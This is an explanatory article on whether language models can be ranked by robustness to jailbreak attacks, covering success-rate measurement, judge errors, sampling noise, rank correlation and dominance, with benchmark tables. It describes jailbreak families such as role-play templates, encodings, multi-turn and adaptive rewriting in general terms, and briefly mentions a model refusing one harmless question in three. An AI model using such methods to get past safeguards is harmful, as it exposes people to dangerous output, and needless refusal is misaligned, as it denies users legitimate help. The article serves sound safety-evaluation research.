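# Can Language Models Be Ranked by Robustness Across Different Jailbreak Attacks?

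## Jailbreak attacks, success rates and rankings of models

Large language models are programs that generate text in response to a written prompt. Developers train most of the widely used ones to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak attack alters such a request, or the conversation around it, so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have described dozens of these attacks. They now test many models against them and publish the results as a leaderboard, a set of grades or a list from most to least robust. Each of these summarizes a larger set of results, one for every model under every attack, and a model that resists one attack may not resist another.

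### Refusals and the attacks on them

Developers decide what their models should refuse. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version had a section called "Stay in bounds", which weighed the user's autonomy against the risk of facilitating harm or abuse. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that section covered every reason for which OpenAI wanted its models to refuse a request.

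Developers can also enforce such rules outside training. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, groups the defences by where they act: a filter on the prompt before it reaches the model, safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the developer places ahead of the user's), further training of the model, intervention while the model produces its answer, and a filter on the finished answer. The "model" in a jailbreak test may therefore be a bare model or a product with several filters around it. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a test platform covering more than 120 models, left the providers' filters on because users meet the systems in that state, so the same model without its filters would count as a different entry.

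These safeguards help, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can sometimes get harmful output just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Researchers mostly test more deliberate attacks, which fall into a few broad types. Fixed templates and role-play put every harmful request inside the same ready-made text, often a fiction or a persona. Encodings disguise the request in a cipher or another unusual form of writing. In automated rewriting, a second language model rewords the request. Multi-turn attacks build up to the request gradually over a conversation. Human red teams, whose job is to find failures before others do, improvise their attacks. Automated search uses an algorithm to try many variations and keep the promising ones.

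Researchers have not agreed on one way to classify jailbreak attacks. Xu and colleagues count seven types. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that builds standard tests, uses four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms for single-prompt attacks alone. Attacks can also be combined. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a ranking by the research organisation FAR.AI, started from 67 building blocks and counted more than a hundred million valid combinations. Any test therefore covers only a selection of attacks that someone has chosen.

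Attacks also differ in whether they are adaptive, revising their prompts based on the target model's replies, or static. Templates and encodings are usually static, while human red teams and multi-turn attacks usually adapt. The attempt budget, the number of tries allowed for each harmful request, matters a great deal for adaptive attacks because the attacker can use each reply to improve the next prompt. Published rankings differ on whether to include adaptive attacks. Deniz and colleagues include one, Timm and colleagues defer them to a later edition, and Maple and colleagues send each prompt once, without revising it in response to the system under test.

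### From a harmful request to a success rate

A test begins with a list of goals, which are harmful requests that the attacker wants answered. The attack T turns a goal G into a new prompt T(G), the model M returns a response M(T(G)), and a judge decides whether that response counts as a success for the attacker. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the judge compares the response with the original goal G and never uses T(G), because the attack may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows.

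The MLCommons benchmark shows how much work each of these steps takes. To choose goals, Maple and colleagues put about 12,000 candidate prompts to twelve systems. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two systems, which suggested that the requests were harmful and answerable. Among these, they preferred prompts that most systems handled safely, because an attack can only break a safeguard that is working. Two reviewers picked 24 goals in each of eleven categories of harm, 264 in all. The team sent every goal unaltered to eight openly available models to get a baseline, and then sent versions altered by the attacks, each in a new single-prompt conversation.

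Their judge is a group of language models working in stages. It gives each response two marks from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats the harmful conduct as acceptable and one for how far it gives the user practical help. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the mark for practical help counts. The team used 859 responses with human labels to choose and calibrate this judge. Other tests use people, rules that look for particular phrases, or trained classifiers. For *JailbreakBench*, an early public benchmark with 100 goals and an open leaderboard, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six automatic judges with the verdicts of three experts before choosing one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the mean success rate of eight attacks on three models was 68.3%,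 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on the judging procedure.

The last step is arithmetic. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of tested goals, or of attempts, on which the judge finds for the attacker:

ASR = 100 × (successes ÷ goals or attempts tested)

An attack success rate (ASR) can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per goal or per attempt. Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 goals ten times and succeeds 50 times, with the successes spread over 30 goals. The ASR is 5% per attempt and 30% per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences of this sort often undermine comparisons between published rates.

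The robustness score is 100 minus the ASR, so a higher score means a safer model. Across all eight models and the eleven attacks they report, Maple and colleagues found an ASR of 18.65%, which gives a robustness score of 81.35. The models produced violations 11.08% of the time when given the unaltered goals, so the attacks account for only part of the failures. The difference, 7.57 percentage points, is the benchmark's Resilience Gap.

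### The table of results

Repeating the test for several models and several attacks fills a table. Each row is a model, each column is an attack, and the cell where row i meets column j holds the robustness score of model i against attack j:

r(i, j) = 100 − ASR(i, j)

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) has a 300-cell table covering ten models and thirty attacks, all tested under one set-up and one judge. It reports attack success rates, so a higher figure means a less robust model. The jailbreak part of *aiXamine* has only three columns: prompt-level manipulation (including role-play), encodings, and adaptive rewriting by an attacking model. Each cell pools many goals into one percentage, so two models with equal scores may have failed on different goals.

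Readers often see a ranking of jailbreak robustness without the scores behind it, and different rankings measure different quantities. Deniz and colleagues average their three columns into a single figure. Maple and colleagues publish a grade and a Resilience Gap for each model, and the grade depends on the model's rate of violations divided by that of a fixed reference model. They withhold each model's scores by category of attack, partly because such detail could help attackers and partly because they cannot yet attach proper margins of error to it. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of serious misuse. They report how many universal jailbreaks they found for each model and roughly what it cost to find one.

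### Orders, and how to measure their agreement

An invented case with three models and three attacks is enough to show the difficulty.

| Model | Role-play template | Encoding | Multi-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Each column on its own gives a total order, meaning that it ranks every pair of models and that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. The order is A, B, C in the role-play column; B, A, C in the encoding column; and A, C, B in the conversation column.

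A is more robust than C in all three columns, but no other pair of models keeps the same order throughout. A cautious reader could record only that result. This would give a partial order, which is as consistent as a total order but may leave some pairs unranked. Here, B would be unranked relative to both A and C. More testing would not help, because even if the figures in the table were exact, B would still be the best of the three against encodings and the worst in conversation. Three of the six possible rankings put A above C, and each column gives a different one of those three, so the agreement among the attacks does not help to choose between them.

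Real tables have more rows, and it is useful to have a number for how far two columns agree. Kendall's tau is the usual one. Take every pair of models and ask whether the two columns put the pair in the same order. Call the pair concordant if they do and discordant if they do not. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs and no ties,

tau = (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q)

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Three models make three pairs. The role-play and encoding rankings differ on the order of A and B but match on the other two pairs, so their tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The role-play and conversation rankings differ only on B and C, so their tau is also about 0.33. The encoding and conversation rankings match only in placing A above C, so their tau is about −0.33.

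Tau is often easier to picture as the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both columns, which is (1 + tau) ÷ 2. A tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order. With n models there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten models make 45 pairs, and reversing one pair changes tau by about 0.04. With three models, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.67, so a high or low tau from a very small table means little.

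Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a stronger version of the encoding attack lowered every model's score by 40 points. This is convenient when some attacks are much more effective than others, but it also means that a one-point lead counts as much as a fifty-point lead.

Ties need a correction, because several models may score 100 against a weak attack. The version called tau-b, as Penn State's *Kendall Tau-b Correlation Coefficient* sets it out, is

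tau-b = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the first column and Y₀ the number tied only in the second. If B had scored 90 against role-play, level with A, then role-play and encoding would have two concordant pairs, no discordant ones and one tie, and tau-b would be 2 ÷ √6, about 0.82. A ten-point change in one cell would have moved the figure from 0.33 to 0.82.

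### Who uses rankings, and the question they raise

Maple and colleagues say a benchmark like theirs could be used for procurement, deciding whether to release a model, and reporting to regulators. They add that anyone building a benchmark for these uses must explain why they included or excluded each attack.

Jailbreak robustness is only one of the things a buyer considers when choosing a model. Deniz and colleagues mention a model that scores 99.3 for safety but refuses one harmless question in three. They also reranked their fifteen best models on nine kinds of test, including jailbreak robustness, under six sets of priorities, such as those of a hospital or a firm that needs a coding assistant. Four different models came first across the six rankings. The mean tau between rankings was 0.455, which means that on average about 27% of model pairs were in a different order from one ranking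 to another.

A developer checking a release only has to compare the new model with the old one, but even two models can't always be ranked. Timm and colleagues had experts assemble the attacks and found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas of misuse, they found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

Regulators increasingly ask for evidence of this kind. Deniz and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute. A regulator who sets a minimum needs only a pass-or-fail threshold, not a full ranking. Timm and colleagues propose such a threshold. They say that a model that fails it lacks safeguards already in use elsewhere, but that passing does not show a model is secure. In July 2026 their random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for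 Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts separate the last two models from the first two but do not show which of the last two is more robust.

A table of robustness scores, with a row for each model and a column for each attack, gives a single ranking if every attack puts the models in the same order, so that tau is 1 for each pair of attacks. If the attacks disagree somewhat, their scores may still be imperfect measurements of one underlying trait, and the models can then be ranked by the best estimate of that trait. Otherwise, anyone who publishes a single ranking has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and that rule can determine the order. In the invented table, ranking by average score gives the order A, B, C, while ranking by each model's lowest score gives A, C, B. If the scores alone don't settle the order, what does a published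 ranking measure about the models, and how much of it comes from the choice of attacks and rule?

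## When two success rates can be compared

A ranking of models rests on many comparisons of the form "against this attack, model A has a lower attack success rate than model B". If those comparisons are unsound, no rule for combining attacks will fix them. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set out the conditions under which two success rates support a conclusion about safety. They draw on measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with quantifying things nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

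### What a success rate estimates

Suppose that in a clinical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. That is a fact about the patients in the trial. Anyone who concludes that the new treatment is better also assumes that the difference would hold for other patients, and that three-year survival is an adequate test of "better", whatever the side effects or the cost. Comparing attack success rates involves the same two assumptions. If an attack gets model A to answer 40 of 100 goals and model B to answer 65, that is a fact about those goals, those responses and that judge. Anyone who concludes that A is more robust also assumes that the difference would hold for goals nobody has tried, and assumes a particular view of what robustness is.

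A success rate is therefore an estimate of something. Chouldechova and colleagues call the quantity behind it the attack success probability, α, and argue that it has no definite value until someone specifies a threat model (s, 𝒟, 𝒞). The success criterion s gives a response 1 if it really is the undesirable behaviour in question and 0 if not, as an ideal expert would when applying a clear policy. 𝒟 is the distribution of goals that the claim is about. 𝒞 covers the conditions of the attack: what the attacker knows, what it may spend, and whether it prepared its prompts on the target model or on a different one. For an attack T that gets one response per goal from model M,

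α = P[ s(M(T(G)); G) = 1 ], with the goal G drawn from 𝒟.

Testers don't have access to s or 𝒟, so they use a judge in place of s and a finite list of goals in place of 𝒟. The ASR they compute from these is an estimate of α.

A meaningful comparison of two success rates must meet two conditions, which Chouldechova and colleagues argue are together sufficient. The first is conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the two values of α, and the comparison must bear on the claim about safety. The second is measurement validity: each success rate must accurately measure its value of α. Precision alone satisfies neither condition. A tester could define success as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

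### Rates that measure different quantities

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and co-authors, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an established automated search. Huang's team collected 392 responses per goal for their own attack and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but collected only one response per goal for the automated search. An attack that succeeds on 1% of single attempts at a goal will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap reflects the number of attempts as well as the attacks.

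That example compares attacks. A ranking of models usually applies one attack to all of them, which removes the most obvious mismatches but leaves subtler ones. Suppose a tester tunes a prompt on model A and then sends it to both A and B. A faces a direct attack and B a transferred one, so the conditions 𝒞 differ even though the prompt is identical. A lower success rate on B might only mean that nobody tuned a prompt against B.

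An attack's design can also make it work better on some models than on others. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that many automated searches try to make the model begin its answer with a stock phrase. A model that normally agrees in different words is harder to push towards that phrase, so it appears more robust than it is. They also ran one such search on Llama 3.1 8B under six set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen, varying details such as message formatting and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% in the five set-ups with a system prompt and was 47% in the one without. Two papers could therefore report success rates 38 points apart for the same attack on the same model.

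### Errors in the goals and in the judge

Even a coherent success rate can be measured badly, for example when the list of goals includes requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined Junjie Chu and co-authors' benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful requests, of which models answered between 31% and 52% without any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that one would clearly break the benchmark's cited policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. On such a benchmark, a model that answers an acceptable request scores as less robust than one that refuses it.

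The judge is the other weak point, and here the effect on a ranking can be worked out. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. With one response per goal,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on models A and B, the expected gap between their measured success rates is (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B). An imperfect judge therefore shrinks the true gap but preserves its sign, as long as it marks real successes more often than real failures. Even a mediocre judge can thus rank models correctly if its error rates are the same on all of them.

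Judge errors are more serious when their rates differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the attack truly succeeds half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. Yet the expected measured success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The figures imply that it catches 76% of real successes on A and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, while on B it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. If those error rates stayed fixed while the true success rates moved to 60% for A and 40% for B, the measured rates would be 52% and 54%, and A would look slightly more robust than B even though its true success rate was 20 points higher.

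There are reasons to expect such differences between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Maksym Andriushchenko and co-authors, who found that two of their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same team's results, their attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a language model as judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared more robust.

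### Eight attacks under three judging procedures

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, gives enough figures to show how often this happens in one table. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 goals, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier assigns a risk score. A rubric-based judge, which is a larger Qwen3 model, checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

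The scores differed most for an attack that translates the request into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric. That made it the most effective of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the least effective by the rubric. The team read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help anyone. The classifier was stricter than the rubric on a fictional-scenario attack, which had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric.

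This reverses the order of the attacks, but it might not change the ranking of the models. If keyword matching inflates the translation attack's success rate equally on all three models, their order stays the same. The published table can be used to check this. The figures below are attack success rates in percent, first averaged over all eight attacks and then for PAIR alone, which is an adaptive form of automated rewriting.

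| Judging procedure | Llama 2, mean of eight | Qwen3, mean of eight | Vicuna, mean of eight | Llama 2, PAIR | Qwen3, PAIR | Vicuna, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 88 | 90 | 96 |
| Trained classifier | 14.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 60 | 34 | 44 |
| Rubric-based judge | 10.0 | 23.3 | 47.3 | 8 | 20 | 34 |

On average, all three procedures rank Llama 2 as the most robust model, followed by Qwen3 and then Vicuna. Nguyen and colleagues therefore claim reversals only in the ranking of attacks, not of models. But the order of the models is less stable within single attacks. Under PAIR, Llama 2 is the most robust of the three according to keyword matching and the rubric, and the least robust according to the classifier. In six of the table's 24 comparisons between two models under one attack, at least two procedures differ on which model is more robust. Some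 of these six differences depend on a single goal out of 50, but the change under PAIR is far larger.

The stable averages give some support for ranking the models, but not much. Under keyword matching, the best and worst of the three models are 42 points apart, so errors would have to be very uneven to reorder them. Models near the top of a current leaderboard are often much closer together. The table is also limited because the team didn't repeat the full experiment, the attacks had different budgets, and the three procedures may not have scored the same response for some attacks.

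### How often judges are wrong

When judges disagree, finding out which of them is wrong requires comparing their verdicts with human ones. Two recent studies did this and reached very different results.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models, using five ways of eliciting harmful answers, one of which was simply asking. They tested four widely used judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to 50%. The classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, would score a random harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B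 above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made it reliable on that model.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six evaluators on two other human-labelled collections and found them much better.

| Collection | Evaluator | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR, 400 responses | JADES | 92.3% | 92.5% |
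| JailbreakQR, 400 responses | StrongREJECT rubric | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| JailbreakQR, 400 responses | HarmBench classifier | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| JailMeter-Eva, 330 responses | JADES | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| JailMeter-Eva, 330 responses | StrongREJECT rubric | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| JailMeter-Eva, 330 responses | JailbreakBench judge | 85.5% | 69.6% |

F1 combines precision, the share of the evaluator's "successes" that are real, with recall, the share of real successes that it finds. JADES, which splits each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each, came first on both collections, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

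The HarmBench classifier scores 88% in one study and around chance in parts of the other, and the choice of responses probably explains much of the gap. Schwinn and colleagues sent people only responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left a high proportion of misleading cases. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of these responses harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), although its text swaps the two percentages. "Near random" therefore describes judges on hard cases, and their accuracy over every response in an ordinary test would be higher. Mu's figures have their own bias, because each of the two collections came from a team that was also proposing one of the evaluators.

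A judge with high accuracy can also give a misleading success rate. JailMeter-Eva contains 73 real successes among its 330 responses. The JailbreakBench judge's precision there was 64.7%, which together with its F1 implies that it found about 55 of the 73 and added about 30 false ones. It would report a success rate of roughly 26%, while people found 22%. The missed successes and the false ones nearly cancel here, but they might not on another model. Mu's results don't show whether they would, because all 330 responses come from a single model and the figures for the other collection pool four models together.

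For a ranking, Schwinn and colleagues' more important finding is that the judge's accuracy depends on the particular pairing of attack and model, since that is exactly when the formula above allows a wrong order. They correct for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision. In one case, the correction moved an attack that makes a very large number of attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest, because every extra attempt had been another chance for a false alarm. Multiplying the expected ASR by precision gives TPR × α, so the correction removes false alarms but not missed successes. If the judge misses more of model A's harmful answers than of model B's, A will still look too robust. Checking for this would require human labels for responses that the judge had passed as safe, and the study has none.

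### Chance

Even with a perfect judge, success rates would carry some uncertainty, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the responses are. For 32% of the prompts, the outcome changed at least once among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Only 5.9% of all responses complied fully, so the average alone would not have shown how often outcomes changed. Nguyen and colleagues also found that results varied between tries. Llama 2 complied with none of their 50 unaltered requests when each was sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, the rubric-based judge found at least one success for half of them.

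Language-model judges also vary from run to run. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when a success had to pass the judge ten times instead of once, but the ranking of the attacks they tested did not change.

The choice of goals adds another source of chance. If n goals are independent draws from 𝒟 and the true success probability is p, the standard error of the success rate, its typical distance from the true value, is

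SE = √( p(1 − p) ÷ n ).

When an attack succeeds on 40% of 100 goals, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 30% to 50%.

Suppose a second model has a success rate of 43%. If the two models faced separate sets of 100 goals, the standard error of the difference would be 7.0 points, more than twice the 3-point gap. With that many goals, the gap would have to be about 14 points to pass the usual 95% test. For a 3-point gap to pass, each model would have to face about 2,100 goals. Beyer and colleagues note that common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 goals.

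Testing both models on the same goals reduces the noise in the difference, because goals that both resist or both answer no longer add to it. Suppose the models differ on 15 of the 100 goals, with the first model alone answering six and the second alone answering nine. The standard error of the difference falls to 3.9 points, which is still more than the gap. The evidence for a ranking would be strongest if the models differed on just three goals and the second answered all three. But even if the models were equally robust, one would answer all three such goals and the other none a quarter of the time. So a 3-point gap on 100 goals, with one response to each, is never enough to rank two models.

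If ten models had attack success rates spread evenly between 20% and 60%, neighbouring models would differ by 4.4 points. Testing each model on a separate set of 100 goals could distinguish the highest rate from the lowest, but not a model from its neighbour.

More attempts per goal are a poor substitute for more goals. Ten attempts on each of 100 goals give 1,000 verdicts, and the formula with n = 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.5 points. But if each goal either always succeeds or always fails, all ten attempts on a goal give the same verdict, and the standard error is still 4.9 points. Averages over attacks require the same caution. In the table above, under the classifier, attacks succeeded in 59 of 400 tests on Llama 2 and 71 of 400 on Qwen3, a 3-point difference in Llama 2's favor. The standard error of that difference would be 2.6 points if all 400 tests on each model were independent,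 but they use the same 50 goals eight times.

Chance also affects training, which matters if the claim is about a developer's methods rather than one finished model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 small models, three trained on each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety training with two random orderings of the examples, producing 150 models. Differences in data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often these models failed to refuse, and repeating the training on the same data accounted for the other 51%. The models had one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the exact split may not carry over. But a developer that retrains a model with the same data and methods may find that it ranks differently by chance.

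### Shared judges and shared goals

One could argue that a good benchmark already avoids most of these problems because it tests every model on the same goals, with the same attack and budget, and uses one judge for all the responses. Any remaining error would then affect all models equally.

A common protocol makes success rates easier to compare. It gives every model nearly the same threat model, which meets most of the requirements for conceptual coherence. Using the same goals removes differences in difficulty and reduces sampling error. Using the same judge removes differences in strictness between laboratories, and better instructions can make judges more consistent. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced separate marking guidelines for each harmful question, which cut the variance between evaluators by at least 76%.

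The last step of the reply is weak because using one judge for all models does not guarantee equal errors on all of them. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT model, on the same 5.27 million responses. The gap between the two judges' success rates varied by up to 24% with the model and up to 25% with the attack. It varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. This pattern would be hard to explain if each judge had made the same errors on every model. At least one judge's errors must have differed between models, and a benchmark that used only that judge would not have revealed the difference.

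Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, since they may make the same errors. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language-model judges the same 900 responses from each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen2.5, the share of responses that the judges counted as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The lowest figures came from small judges, which tended to label harmful answers as evasive when the attack had presented them as fiction. Two of these judges missed all 26 fictional answers from Qwen2.5 that the study's reference judge had counted as compliant. Such errors depend on the attack, and they will affect two models unequally if fiction works better on one than on the other.

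The eight judges disagreed about the success rates, but all of them found Gemma more robust than Qwen2.5. Human raters, working from small samples, found similar rates of 27.1% for Qwen2.5 and 28.2% for Gemma. After adjustment for how Bin Safi drew the samples, their effective sizes are 59 and 33 responses, so the standard errors are around 6 and 8 percentage points. Every judge found a gap of under 7 points between the models, and the human ratings are too imprecise to rule out a gap that small. The human rates are also too close together to support the judges' order. On several harmful behaviours, the judges tested by Schwinn and colleagues were almost unanimous and mostly wrong, which is more direct evidence against trusting a consensus.

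Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, and using statistical corrections where they differ. Solving the earlier formula for α gives one:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

In the example, correcting for the judge's errors turns the misleading 46% and 60% back into 50% for both systems. But the correction requires estimating TPR and FPR from human labels. Suppose people check 100 random responses from each system, about half of them real successes. The uncertainty in the error rates alone then gives each corrected figure a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the corrected gap would have to exceed 18 points to pass the 95% test. Sampling error from the goals would raise that threshold further. A table with thirty attacks would need labels for each of them, because a judge's error rates on one attack may not hold for another.

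## Being more robust against every attack

The order of two models may differ from one attack to another, even when every comparison in a table is sound. Some pairs of models can still be ranked without deciding which attacks matter most. If model A does at least as well as model B against every attack, and better against at least one, then A dominates B and ranks above it.

### Why dominance does not depend on weights

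Most rankings combine the columns of the table by averaging them, which gives every attack the same weight. Someone with different concerns might give more weight to some attacks than to others. Let w_j be the weight on attack j, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The weighted score of model i is

S(i) = Σ w_j × r(i, j), summed over all attacks j.

A scores at least as high as B under every such set of weights exactly when A is at least as good as B against every attack. The proof starts from the difference between the two scores:

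S(A) − S(B) = Σ w_j × [r(A, j) − r(B, j)].

If A is at least as good against every attack, no term in this sum is negative, so the sum isn't either. Conversely, suppose A scores at least as high under every set of weights. If all the weight is on a single attack k, the difference in scores is r(A, k) − r(B, k), so A must be at least as good against k. Since k could be any attack, A is at least as good against all of them.

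*Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) proved this result for indices that rank countries. Its main example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averages scores for health, education and income. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no choice of weights can reverse its lead. Canada was ahead of Ireland on health, and would overtake it if 0.05 of the weight moved to health from each of the other two components.

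Dominance has other advantages over an average. It depends only on the order of the models within each column, so a stricter judge or a stronger version of an attack doesn't affect it as long as that order stays the same. It also carries over to rules that don't use weights, such as comparing lowest scores, because if A dominates B, then A's lowest score is at least as high as B's. And it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two models depends only on results for those two. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a major advantage over methods based on average ranks.

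### Three meanings of a single order

People who say that a group of models has a clear order of robustness may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

They may mean that in every pair of models, one dominates the other. Every attack then gives the same order, apart from ties, and so does every set of positive weights. Anyone with the table can check this.

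They may mean that a single latent trait, an unobserved quantity that explains the results, lies behind the scores. In its simplest form,

r(i, j) = f_j(θ_i) + e(i, j),

where θ_i is the robustness of model i, f_j is an increasing function that turns robustness into a score against attack j, and e(i, j) covers chance and anything peculiar to that model under that attack. Without the last term, the models would form a chain. With it, a single trait can produce a table in which many pairs are unranked. Nor does a chain prove that there is a single trait. Suppose developers happened to improve their refusal training and their filters for encoded text at the same time. Newer models would dominate older ones, but two separate safeguards would be responsible, and a model with only one of them would break the chain. A single trait also gives some reason to expect the same order against an attack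 that nobody has tried, which a chain alone does not.

Or they may mean that the order holds for the weights they chose. Weights produce an order from any table, even one of random numbers, so the order is only as convincing as the reasons for the weights. In the invented example with models A, B and C, equal weights put A above B, but B ranks above A if the encoding attack gets more than 44% of the weight and the other two attacks split the rest equally.

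### Nine models and three attacks

aiXamine, a platform built by Deniz and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, runs 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Three are jailbreak attacks: PAIR (adaptive rewriting), Jailbroken (fixed templates) and Cipher (encodings). The jailbreak results are few enough to check by hand.

The team sent each test prompt once, at temperature 0 to remove most of the randomness from the answers. They list no special judge for the jailbreak tests, so the platform's general judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, apparently scored them. That judge's scores had a correlation of 0.985 with a second judge's across all nine groups of tests. Despite this close overall agreement, the scores could still be less accurate for some models or attacks than for others.

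The table gives robustness scores for nine of the eleven models tested through APIs. For the other two, Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, the paper gives only an average over the three attacks. Several labels suggest larger models than the ones tested: "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Because these models are smaller and the tests date from late 2025, the results are weak evidence about each developer's best current model.

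| Model | PAIR (adaptive rewriting) | Jailbroken (templates) | Cipher (encodings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 96.00 | 99.52 | 99.88 |
| GPT-5 | 75.00 | 98.82 | 96.80 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.00 | 99.10 | 97.12 |
| Grok 4 | 23.00 | 96.77 | 99.72 |
| Claude-3.5 | 41.00 | 99.07 | 71.55 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.00 | 94.90 | 96.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.11 | 83.13 | 61.13 |
| GPT-4o | 5.00 | 84.21 | 64.85 |
| Grok 3 | 0.00 | 68.41 | 73.67 |

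Claude-4.5 has the highest score in every column, so it dominates the other eight models. GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4 each dominate the bottom four models, which are Gemini 3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok 3. Gemini 3 dominates the three models below it, and Claude-3.5 dominates DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Dominance ranks 8 + 12 + 3 + 2 = 25 of the 36 pairs and leaves 11 unranked.

If the three columns were unrelated, one model would lead the other in all three for only a quarter of pairs, or about nine. The actual count is 25 of 36 pairs, which is a lot of agreement but well short of a complete ranking. That share (69.4%) is coincidentally close to what Foster and colleagues found in the Human Development Index, where dominance ranked 69.8% of 15,576 pairs of countries.

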